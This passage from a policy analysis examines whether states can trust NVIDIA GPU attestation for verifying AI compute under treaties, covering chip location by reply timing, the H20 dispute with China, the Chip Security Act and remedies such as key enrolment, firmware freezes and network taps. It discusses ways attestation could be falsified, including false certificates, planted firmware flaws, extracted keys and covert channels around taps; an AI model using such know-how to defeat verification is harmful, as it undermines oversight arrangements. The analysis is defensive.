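If each person who knows a secret has a 2% chance of revealing it each year (w = 2%), a secret known to five people has about a 40% chance of coming out within five years. With 50 people, the chance is over 99%. This favours the verifying state if the deception needs a team of firmware engineers, but a false provisioner certificate might need only a handful of people. The government could choose them for their loyalty and threaten them with prosecution, which would lower w. A leak helps the verifying state only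 if it can tell the leak from a hoax or a false claim made out of a grudge.

Outside researchers are most useful against dishonest firmware. *Double Blind Evals* argues that the vendor's closed layer is the same for every user, so an operator can't vary it to target one victim. That argument is about dishonest operators of AMD and Intel processors, but part of it also applies to NVIDIA. If an agreement allowed only firmware that NVIDIA also sells worldwide, thousands of customers and researchers could study the file containing any hidden function. NVIDIA would be taking a greater risk than if it could send one site a special version.

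A function planted in the firmware to falsify reports wouldn't necessarily harm every customer equally, because the same firmware can behave differently on particular GPUs or after a secret command. Even if researchers found the flaw, they might not recognise it as deliberate or be able to prove that it was. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives the example of ÆPIC Leak, a mistake in a processor's microcode that left old data where software could read it. An attacker could use it to extract secrets and forge attestations without touching the hardware. A manufacturer that had planted the same flaw deliberately could also have called it a mistake and issued the same fix. This lowers the penalty a manufacturer can expect for cheating.

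Researchers are even less likely to find a false certificate, since probably only the government using it and the state it deceives would see it. Issuing a false certificate also takes fewer accomplices than the other ways of falsifying a report.

### Ten thousand reports from one signer

Ansari judges it economically implausible to probe or edit thousands of chips individually, so the site's 10,000 reports are close to 10,000 separate pieces of evidence if the host would have to break into its chips one at a time to falsify them. They are closer to a single piece of evidence if the concern is that NVIDIA might falsify them, because every report relies on the same root certificate. Whoever can misuse the authority beneath that certificate for one GPU can do so for all of them.

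Suppose that a cheater has a probability of 0.3 of suborning any given signer, whether by legal order, bribery or theft. If the evidence rests on one signer, the cheater can falsify all of it with probability 0.3, whether the site sends ten reports or 10,000. If three independent signers each have to confirm the same fact, the cheater must suborn all three, and the probability is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

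The word "independent" does most of the work here. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of a single event that compromises all three signers, such as an order from a government with jurisdiction over them. If each signer's overall risk stays at 0.3, its risk in the remaining cases is about 0.22, and the probability that all three fail is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22^3 ≈ 0.11

This is about four times the figure for independent signers. If all three would always obey the same government, the probability goes back to 0.3.

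The CPU's and GPU's reports describe different things, so neither signer can correct a false statement by the other. If falsifying either report would be enough to cheat, a second independent signer would give a cheater another way to succeed.

| Arrangement | Probability that a cheater can falsify the evidence |
|---|---|
| One signer | 0.3 |
| Three independent signers who must confirm the same fact | 0.027 |
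| The same three, with a 10% chance of one order that binds them all | 0.11 |
| Two independent signers who cover different parts, where falsifying either is enough | 0.51 |

Current commercial attestation is closest to the last row, except that its signers aren't independent of the US government. Intel and AMD, which make the compatible CPUs, are American companies, as is NVIDIA. A combined CPU and GPU report would give a rival signatures from two companies, but the US government could compel both.

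## Chip location reporting and China's dispute with NVIDIA

Since 2025, US lawmakers have pushed for exported AI chips to report their location, so that the government can find out whether any have been smuggled to China. This is the closest real case so far to the running example, because GPUs in foreign data centres would send evidence about themselves, and a government would use it to judge whether their owners had kept to a rule. However, the rule is an export licence, not a treaty, and the government that receives the evidence is NVIDIA's own. China's internet regulator has questioned NVIDIA over whether the chips it sells in China could be tracked and switched off from abroad.

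### Finding a chip by timing its replies

None of the 31 claims in NVIDIA's attestation results gives a location, and a chip can't easily determine its own. Satellite signals rarely reach a server room, and an owner could broadcast false ones to fake the chip's location. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* describes an alternative using "landmark" servers at known places.

1. A landmark server sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
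2. The chip signs the nonce with a private key that its hardware protects, and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature against the chip's certificate.

The signature ties the reply to one chip. Without it, any computer next to the server could answer in the chip's place. The time sets a limit on the distance. If the round trip takes t and signals travel at speed v, the distance d satisfies

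d ≤ v × t / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. It is probably much closer, since cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows.

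A state could build a radio link that carries signals faster than fibre, because radio waves travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second. A cautious checker would assume that speed, which raises the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 km.

The chip's processing time is a bigger problem. If the chip needed 100 milliseconds to produce a signature, the limit would grow by 10,000 km, a quarter of the way around the Earth. The server could subtract the shortest time that signing normally takes, but this would be safe only if the owner couldn't speed the chip up. Alternatively, the chip and server could agree on a shared secret beforehand, so that the timed reply needs only a very quick calculation.

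El Español gives the example of a chip licensed for Singapore that starts to answer as if it were in China. Suppose a server in Singapore normally gets a reply within 1 millisecond, which puts the chip within 100 km. If somebody moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the fastest possible reply by fibre would take 26 milliseconds. One slow reply would prove little, because network congestion can also cause delays. The server should repeat the test and keep the shortest time, since a single fast reply is enough to establish the chip's maximum distance.

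The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington, has estimated the method's precision. El Español gives CSET's best case as about 20 km, while Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives it as about 20 miles (32 km). Either would be enough to tell a chip in Singapore from one in Shenzhen, but not from one in Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait, so the method may not establish which country a chip is in when it is near a border.

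Dorsey (2026) says in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, that developers have demonstrated delay-based location on H100s. The method therefore may not need new chips.

### What the timing cannot show

A chip that is switched off, in storage or offline sends no reply, and the server can't distinguish between these cases. A prompt reply doesn't show what the chip is computing or for whom. A Chinese company could rent a correctly located GPU in Malaysia over the internet, and the reply time would be the same as for a local customer.

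The method also locates the key, which may not be in the chip. Someone who had extracted a GPU's private key could use a program near the landmark server to sign the replies while the GPU worked in another country. El Español reports an experiment that derived unique identifiers for H200s from tiny manufacturing differences. Such identifiers might help confirm that the original chip is answering, though they would need protection against copying too.

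A landmark server near the site of 10,000 GPUs could confirm that every key was still in the area. In the TEE.fail experiments, the researchers presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer. The location check would prevent this if the other computer were on another continent, but not if it were in the next room.

Timing has one advantage over the rest of NVIDIA's attestation because anyone can run a server with a clock. A verifying state could make its own measurements and would need NVIDIA only for the certificate behind the signature.

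### The dispute over the H20

In April 2025, the US government restricted sales to China of the H20, NVIDIA's Hopper GPU for that market. The next month, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, was preparing a bill on chip smuggling. Foster said the technology to track chips was readily available and much of it was already built into NVIDIA's products. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. Foster wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and separate rules for preventing unlicensed chips from starting up.

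On 15 May, a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill would have required AI chip makers to include location-verification technology in their chips before exporting them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Senate version the same month.

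In July, the US government promised to lift the restrictions on the H20, and NVIDIA said it would resume sales. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned the company. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the CAC referred to the American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said US AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips have mature technology for location tracking and remote shutdown. Citing China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, the CAC told NVIDIA to explain the "backdoor security risks" of the H20 and submit supporting documents. It didn't identify the experts or describe a test of an H20.

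NVIDIA replied within about a week, in a blog post in English and Chinese by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Reber denied that NVIDIA's chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and urged American policymakers to drop their proposals for tracking and disabling features. He argued that a hidden control is a permanent flaw that hackers will eventually find. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and contrasted it with layered safeguards, independent testing and the user's consent.

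Both sides had other reasons for their positions. NVIDIA had recently said that its revenue forecast would have been about $8 billion higher if it could have kept selling the H20. China wanted its companies to buy more domestic chips, and a security warning about an American chip could also serve that goal.

China's later decisions don't suggest that it saw the risk as ruling out all purchases. In January 2026, it allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200, a more powerful Hopper GPU, according to the Washington Examiner's summary of a Reuters report. NVIDIA has since stopped selling the H200 in China, though the reason is unclear. None of the accounts discussed here includes the documents that NVIDIA submitted or a published finding by the CAC about the H20.

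### NVIDIA's monitoring software

In December 2025, sources told reporters that NVIDIA had built a location feature and demonstrated it privately. TRT World describes it as an optional software update that uses the GPU's confidential-computing functions and the delay in communicating with servers run by NVIDIA. An NVIDIA official quoted in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* expected it to be about as accurate as other internet-based location services. It would come first to Blackwell chips, which have more security features for attestation than Hopper and Ampere chips.

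NVIDIA announced the software the same month but didn't mention measuring delays. It described an opt-in service that customers install themselves to monitor their GPUs, and repeated that the GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

The service, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available and free, according to a technical post by NVIDIA. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) dates the post to 11 May 2026. An agent, a small program on each server, collects data and sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The agent can read the server's state but not change it.

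| Data | What the agent sends |
|---|---|
| GPU activity | Power, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation, memory use and errors |
| Server and network | CPU, disk and memory use, and the state of the links between GPUs |
| Inventory | Hardware, operating system and driver versions |
| Integrity | Signed measurements, which NRAS checks daily or on demand (Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation only) |

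NVIDIA (2026) publishes the agent's code under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can read, modify and reuse it. Customers can also write sample output to their own disks to see what data the agent would send. They can't check in the same way what happens to the data once it reaches NVIDIA's managed cloud service, which keeps it for 365 days by default.

Fleet Intelligence collects data on how hard each GPU is working, which a treaty would need and the attestation report lacks. But NVIDIA doesn't describe the GPU as signing these readings, and the agent that reports them runs on the owner's machine. An owner could modify the agent to report that a GPU was idle while it trained a forbidden model. Fleet Intelligence doesn't offer attestation on Hopper GPUs, which include the H20 and H100.

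The location data are also less reliable than the name "location verification" suggests. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, operators sort their machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre, a state or a country. The release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* state that the agent assigns zones automatically from version 1.4.1, but don't explain how it determines where a machine is. Version 1.5 added inventory reports that NVIDIA signs. The signature shows that nobody altered the report after NVIDIA issued it, but not that the reported location is correct.

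The notes for versions 1.1 to 1.9 describe no landmark servers or latency-based check. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool does use latency, so NVIDIA may have added the check without documenting it. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* called the location tool unreleased. The monitoring service had been available for about five months by then, so that description fits only the latency-based check.

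The same article reports that Lava, an Israeli security company, found 32 B300 GPUs in China Telecom's network through another NVIDIA monitoring tool. Outsiders can often reach this tool, and it doesn't always ask for a password. Lava couldn't determine where the GPUs physically were. The leak came from software that operators can choose to install, not from a hidden function of the chip, but it gives Chinese security officials a valid reason to be cautious about NVIDIA's tools.

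On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that certain "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States must use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. NVIDIA says the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, ten times as many as the site in the running example. NVIDIA will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are where they should be. It has given no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed any penalties.

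### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records a vote of 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. In July, senators put the act into a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the defence bill included the act, but that the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it.

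In the most recent report, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland says that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century.

The Chip Security Act no longer depends on chips that can report their own location. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House committee approved. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so that it could reliably verify whether anyone had diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado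 a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists sworn statements by companies as another option, and points out that the Act wouldn't let anyone disable a diverted chip.

Rehman objects that periodic inspections needn't be random or unannounced. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment or bring back missing chips before the inspectors arrive. Timed replies could help between visits, because a server can send them at any moment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, timed replies are the hardest of the options to circumvent, and CSET found them the most cost-effective.

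In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, disputed that the technology was ready, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that NVIDIA's representatives told him the opposite in private, though never in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a valid licence before it could connect. That would be much closer to the remote shutdown that the CAC complained about.

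### Allegations and evidence

| Claim | Who made it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The H20 has mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown | CAC, citing unnamed US experts | No published test in the sources discussed here shows either function |
| NVIDIA's GPUs have no backdoors, kill switches or hardware tracking | NVIDIA | No published finding in those sources contradicts it, but outsiders can't confirm it because the firmware is closed |
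| Tracking requirements may be infeasible | Semiconductor Industry Association | Developers have demonstrated delay-based location on a small scale, but not publicly across a large fleet |
| NVIDIA could meet the Act's requirements | Foster | One lawmaker's account of private conversations |
| Fleet Intelligence can verify where chips are | NVIDIA | The service records locations, but NVIDIA hasn't documented how it checks them |

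The CAC had some basis for its concern. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, the H20 and H800 support confidential computing, so both can produce the kind of signed report that a location check could be built on. This fits Foster's remark that much of the technology was already in the chips, but it doesn't show that an H20 reports its position to anyone, and it has no bearing on remote shutdown. The Americans had described these functions mostly as possibilities, but the CAC described them as finished.

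NVIDIA's denial of backdoors is compatible with its location software. A program that the customer installs, and whose source code the customer can read, isn't a backdoor in the ordinary sense. An operator can leave it out unless NVIDIA requires it as a condition of doing business. NVIDIA called the software opt-in in December 2025 and began to require it of some customers less than a year later. A Chinese official could fairly conclude that NVIDIA's current assurances don't bind it in the future, particularly since US law can override the company's preferences.

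NVIDIA and China are partly arguing about different things. NVIDIA addressed what its chips do now, but a host state also has to consider what a firmware update could make them do, which might include the remote shutdown that Petrie and Aarne think possible. Inspecting today's H20 could settle the CAC's allegation, but the concern about future updates would remain.

The American programme could also produce evidence about how accurate location reports are, because NVIDIA plans to visit sites as well as monitor them. Suppose inspectors chose 1,000 GPUs at random from the whole fleet, arrived unannounced, and found every one at its reported location. They could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the fleet's reported locations were wrong, because if 0.3% were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. A rival government would have reason to take this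 result seriously only if its own inspectors had taken part.

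## Ways to depend less on NVIDIA

NVIDIA can certify false keys, sign firmware that misreports, change the reference values, and withhold or revoke its services. Two states that wanted to use its GPUs under a treaty could limit each of these powers. Some methods would work on the 10,000 GPUs already at the site. Others need new chips or replace the GPU's report with evidence from separate equipment. Cheaper methods generally require more trust in NVIDIA.

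### Enrolling the keys of existing GPUs

Verification software normally accepts any GPU whose certificates lead back to NVIDIA's root certificate. The two states could have it accept only those GPUs that their own inspectors have tested.

1. Inspectors from both states disconnect a server from all outside networks and start it with software they brought with them.
2. They send each GPU a nonce and check the signature on its report.
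3. Each team records the GPU's serial number and the public half of its device identity key.
4. The teams compare their lists and sign them.
5. From then on, the checking software rejects a report from any key that isn't on the list, even if NVIDIA has certified it.

Petrie and Aarne suggest something similar for chips of their own design. Each party that monitors the manufacturing would publish its own table of device keys, and outsiders could check that the tables agree.

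A false key certified after joint enrolment would be useless, because neither list would include it. Cutting the network connection during the test prevents a program elsewhere from answering in the chip's place. But enrolment doesn't help if NVIDIA kept copies of the genuine private keys, and it doesn't affect what the firmware does.

If a team needed 30 minutes for each of the site's 1,250 servers, ten teams would finish in about 63 hours, or eight working days. Inspectors would have to return to enrol replacement GPUs. The method uses only functions that current GPUs have, but no source discussed here describes a trial of it.

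Gloria Z thinks people will always have to trust the origin of a chip's keys unless the chip's identity comes from something like a physically unclonable function. This is a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences, so the manufacturer doesn't have to load a secret into the chip. Adding one would require new silicon. Even then, Petrie and Aarne point out, the key passes through wires and registers whenever the chip uses it, and an attacker might read it there. Dishonest firmware might also be able to copy it.

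### Freezing the firmware and publishing every release

The states could also agree on a fixed set of firmware. Each would keep the files, their reference values, and a list of approved combinations that both had signed. The checking software would use this list instead of NVIDIA's current reference files, so NVIDIA couldn't get altered firmware accepted by publishing a new value. The host state also wouldn't have to accept NVIDIA's future releases in advance.

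A firmware freeze costs little and could start now. The states could allow a set period, say 60 days, to examine each security fix, and accept both the old and new versions in the meantime. During that period, the host state would have GPUs with a known flaw, and its engineers might use the fix to work out how to exploit that flaw. A freeze also leaves in place any hidden function that was in the firmware from the start.

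When the firmware does have to change, a public log can show whether everyone is getting the same release. Such logs usually arrange their entries in a tree. Each file has a hash, and each pair of hashes produces another:

parent = H(left ‖ right)

The hashing continues up to a single top hash, which changes if anyone alters or removes an entry. To prove that a file is in a log of 1,000 releases, the operator supplies about ten hashes, or 480 bytes with SHA-384. The checking software would reject firmware that wasn't in the log.

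Gloria Z recommends such logs to protect against a company giving one user a doctored version of its software. For GPUs, a log would prevent NVIDIA from making special firmware for one site without publishing the hash. The log's operator could still show the two states different logs, so each state should keep a full copy and compare its top hash with the other's.

The states could start a log of releases from the reference files that NVIDIA already publishes. The log would be complete only if NVIDIA had to enter every release before the GPUs could use it. A similar log of certificates would expose an extra provisioner authority, though it might reveal how many chips NVIDIA makes. Neither log would expose a hidden function in a release that went to every customer.

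### Inspecting the source code

Inspectors would need to read the firmware's source code to look for hidden functions. NVIDIA could let experts from both states do this in a secure room. They would then compile the code on clean computers and compare the result with the released file, leaving out NVIDIA's signature. If the two matched exactly, they would know they had read the code that the GPUs run. They could also repeat NVIDIA's mathematical proofs about some of its firmware.

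Letting outside reviewers inspect the firmware's source code would make it harder for NVIDIA to sign firmware that misreports. However, reviewers can miss a well-disguised function, and the source doesn't show what is in the silicon. The builds must also be reproducible so that reviewers can check that the signed firmware matches the source, and it isn't clear whether NVIDIA's are.

Inspection would also help the host state attack its own GPUs. Its experts would be looking for flaws, and they might not report the most useful ones. If the site were in China, the United States would therefore have a reason beyond protecting trade secrets to oppose giving Chinese experts access. A third country's experts could read the code instead, but both states would have to trust them.

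### Keeping their own record of revocations

NVIDIA's power to revoke certificates is easier to limit. Each state could request the status of every certificate once a day and store NVIDIA's signed replies. Even at 2 kilobytes each, the replies for the site's 10,000 device certificates would take up only 20 megabytes a day. The states would also agree that a revocation doesn't count against a GPU until both have examined the reason for it.

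NVIDIA could then no longer make a compliant site fail by revoking a certificate, and an outage wouldn't stop the checks. NVIDIA's Trust Outpost stores the same data, but NVIDIA's decisions still apply there. The drawback is that if someone had stolen a GPU's key, false reports signed with it would continue to pass while the states discussed the revocation. The states could reduce this risk by suspending the GPU during the discussion, without counting the suspension as a violation. They could still do little if NVIDIA knew about a theft and didn't revoke the certificate.

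### A second signature at start-up

Current GPUs run any firmware that NVIDIA has signed. A new chip could require further signatures, for example from each state or an international body. In the version that Petrie and Aarne describe, the chip stores the public keys of *n* authorised signers. It hashes the new firmware, counts the valid signatures from different signers, and installs the firmware only if there are at least *k*.

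An ordinary firmware update couldn't make this rule reliable. NVIDIA could release firmware that requires a second signature on the next program in the start-up chain, but it could later sign a replacement that doesn't, so the rule has to be in the part of the chip that nobody can change.

Choosing *k* and *n* involves a compromise. Suppose each signer has a 30% chance of approving dishonest firmware, because of pressure, bribery or error, and a 10% chance of blocking a security fix that the site needs. If the signers act independently, the results are as follows.

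| Signatures required | Dishonest firmware gets through | A needed fix is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's alone | 30% | 10% |
| Both of two | 9% | 19% |
| Two of three | 22% | 3% |
| All three | 3% | 27% |

If firmware needs signatures from two of three parties, and two of those parties are American, the US government might be able to approve it by itself. Extra signatures also add little if the signers haven't read the source code, because they would be approving a file they didn't understand.

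New chips take time to replace old ones. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding changes to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the previous generation would stay useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start.

### Open root-of-trust designs

A second signature doesn't help if the circuit that checks it was designed to give false results. OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for a chip's root of trust, with Caliptra intended for data-centre chips. Anyone can study them for hidden functions, but outsiders can't do this with NVIDIA's FSP. Gloria Z notes that companies have put some open designs into commercial products, including Chromebooks.

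The sources discussed here don't show whether NVIDIA ships either design. Since NVIDIA built its security architecture in-house, the FSP probably isn't based on an open design, but NVIDIA could use one elsewhere on the board or in a later generation.

An open root of trust would limit NVIDIA's ability to hide a function in the first code and circuits that run. But the GSP could still run closed firmware, and NVIDIA could still control the keys. The states would also need to know that the factory had built the published design. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips, and using field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. An FPGA's regular structure may be easier to inspect, and its maker can't know in advance exactly which circuit to sabotage.

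### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate open-source processor. The authors call the design flexHEG. It would work roughly like this:

1. All data and instructions for the AI chip pass through the open processor.
2. The processor checks the work against agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs.
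3. It signs a certificate with the result, so the data and the model don't have to leave the enclosure.
4. Sensors or seals on the enclosure show whether anyone has opened it.
5. The processor installs new firmware only if enough of the parties have signed it.

The open processor wouldn't have to rely on the AI chip's reports about itself. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 groups of cores in a Blackwell chip, which would let it recheck about 0.5% of the chip's calculations, chosen at random.

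This would also supply the count of operations that NVIDIA's reports lack. Each processor would keep a separate total for every chip that had contributed to its data, and send these totals along with the data. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. The first chip would then record 3,000 operations, whereas with a single running total it could count its own work twice and record 5,000. For a million chips, the list of totals would take only about 30 megabytes.

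If the parties monitored production together, flexHEG could limit all four of NVIDIA's powers. The parties would publish the device keys and approve the firmware. The chip's owner could compile that firmware from public source code, and the system could run without an outside connection. The remaining weakness is physical. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. An enclosure used to check past conduct only needs to reveal tampering, so cameras, guards and random inspections could make up for some of this weakness.

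Repairs would complicate the guarding. Petrie and Aarne cite a training run on 16,000 H100s at Meta that had 466 interruptions in 54 days, with hardware problems causing most of the unexpected ones. At that rate, the site in the running example would have about five interruptions a day. Inspectors might have to attend whenever a fault required opening an enclosure, though not every fault would.

The processor could be part of a future AI chip or replace the network card in an existing server. Petrie and Aarne outline a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million. They think deployment could follow within two to four years if the parts are easy to integrate, and later if chip designers have to build them in. They aim to add no more than 1–2% to the cost of a data centre in ordinary use, and suggest that 20% might be acceptable with strong political support. According to Petrie and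 colleagues, a prototype costs less than $5,000 per unit, but it doesn't meet all of the proposal's security requirements.

### Network taps and repeated work

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system that doesn't rely on NVIDIA's signatures. The system would record the traffic entering and leaving groups of GPUs, and later repeat a random sample of the work. A site with 10,000 GPUs would have 40 groups of 250. The paper is a working draft from MIRI, and Cankaya asks specialists to point out its mistakes.

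1. A network tap copies all the traffic that crosses a group's outside link. It hashes the traffic in small batches and sends only the hashes to the two states.
2. The host state stores the traffic, with a record of what each part contains.
3. The verifying state chooses some of the hashes at random.
4. The host state puts the matching data into an isolated room at the site, along with the model and the settings it used.
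5. Computers supplied by the host state, the verifying state and a third party each check the data against the hashes and repeat the work.
6. If the three agree, the room releases a short result to both states.

Neither state has to trust the other's electronics. A splitter made of fused glass fibres would give the host state a copy of everything the verifying state's tap sends out. The host could recompute the hashes to confirm that no secrets were leaving with them. It would also convert the outgoing light to an electrical signal and back, which removes information hidden in the light itself. The verifying state would get a copy of the converted signal to confirm that the host hadn't changed the hashes. Both states would have to inspect the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures, but these contain no computer chips.

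A verifying state may need fast AI chips it doesn't trust, including NVIDIA's, to repeat a large model's work in reasonable time. Cankaya proposes that a small, trusted computer give the fast chip only the inputs, then compare the chip's answer with the host's. The chip can't simply copy the host's answer because it never receives it. This protection might fail if the same hidden function in both sides' chips changed their results in the same way.

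Small differences in rounding also make it hard to repeat AI work exactly. Cankaya argues that the host can solve this by recording a few details, such as the type of hardware, the software versions and how many requests it processed together. Software can then reproduce the same rounding on a different type of processor. Cankaya demonstrated this on a 4-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards.

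The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the site. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifying state can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. The taps also run all the time, so if the host switched to an unapproved VM at midnight, the hashes would cover that VM's traffic, and the host would have to explain it if challenged.

A host could try to get around the taps by sending data through radio signals or power lines. Cankaya thinks filters and jamming can realistically keep such channels below kilobits per second. At 1 kilobit per second, sending out a model with 100 billion one-byte parameters would take about 25 years. But the same channel could carry about 20 words of plain text per second, so the host might still be able to use a forbidden model to answer questions.

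Training is harder to monitor than running finished models, because the GPUs in different groups exchange far more data. The states would need either much faster taps or a single boundary around the whole cluster. It isn't yet clear whether fibre splitters will work reliably at those speeds.

Cankaya's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors. At $30,000 per GPU, those limits would be $30 million and $3 million for this site. Cankaya also wants deployment to take weeks or months, using parts that manufacturers already sell, but nobody has yet built and tested the complete system. Its security would depend on guards and correct installation, and the overview leaves the details of secure installation for later work.

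The isolated room creates a risk for the host state because the verifying state's computers would process the host's models and customer data there. A deliberate fault could leak one bit, so the states would have to limit how many faults they allowed. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the room. They prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, one GPU took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (pieces of text). At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce 3,000 proofs in just under seven hours. Larger models would take longer, and current methods can't easily reproduce the computation's exact rounding.

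### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | NVIDIA's power that it limits | What remains | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states record each GPU's public key | Certifying false keys | Copied private keys, dishonest firmware | Days of inspection; possible with current GPUs |
| Both states hold a fixed list of firmware | Changing reference values, introducing new firmware | Hidden functions and flaws already in the frozen versions | Cheap; possible now, but riskier with age |
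| A public log lists every release | Making special firmware for one site | Hidden functions in firmware that everyone receives | Cheap; a complete log needs NVIDIA's help |
| Inspectors read and compile the source | Hiding functions in firmware | Missed functions, dishonest silicon | Cost unknown; needs NVIDIA's consent and reproducible builds |
| Both states store certificate status and review revocations | Withholding that status, revoking without good reason | Slower response to stolen keys | Cheap; possible now |
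| The chip requires a second signature | Signing firmware alone | Signers who act together, dishonest silicon | New chips; about 4–8 years to replace current ones |
| The chip has an open root of trust | Hiding functions in the first stage | Closed firmware elsewhere, the factory, the keys | Designs exist; use in NVIDIA's GPUs not established |
| FlexHEG in guarded enclosures | All four | Physical attacks by states, sabotage of the design | $10–100 million for research; 2–4 years if integration is easy |
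| Taps and repeated work | All four, because the evidence doesn't use NVIDIA's signatures | Undeclared sites, hidden channels, faulty installation | Target below 10% of hardware cost; complete system untested |

The measures for existing GPUs work best together. Enrolment and a firmware freeze would leave NVIDIA few ways to falsify attestation reports after the inspection, other than those it had prepared beforehand. But they don't add anything to the attestation report, so a valid result still wouldn't show what the GPU had computed. Only flexHEG and the taps would address that.

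### Whether rivals can trust the same chip

Petrie and colleagues think an open, auditable device could serve as the trusted third party that international agreements usually lack. Their best argument is that each state could check the device itself. The device's processor would be much smaller than an AI chip and contain no trade secrets, so its designers could publish everything. If the states also inspected production at random, no state would have to rely on the word of another state or the manufacturer.

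This is convincing for the design but less so for the finished chip. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a circuit by changing only the impurities in its silicon. They added no components, and the change was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Random inspection is much weaker against such changes. If 1% of the chips are altered and a scan always detects the alteration, 300 random scans have about a 95% chance of finding an altered chip. If scans detect only one altered chip in 20, the chance falls to 14%, and if they can't detect the change, more scans won't help.

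Petrie and colleagues, who support flexHEG, were confident in 2024 that some version was feasible but unsure how secure or verifiable it could be. Petrie and Aarne later warned that states taking part in the design could introduce subtle weaknesses that "may be highly difficult to confidently protect against". One defence they propose is to give the same instructions to processors from several manufacturers and compare the outputs.

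Cankaya recommends that researchers give low priority to work on AI chips that two rivals can both trust. The strongest support comes from nuclear arms control, where researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust. According to Cankaya, they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya also quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system."

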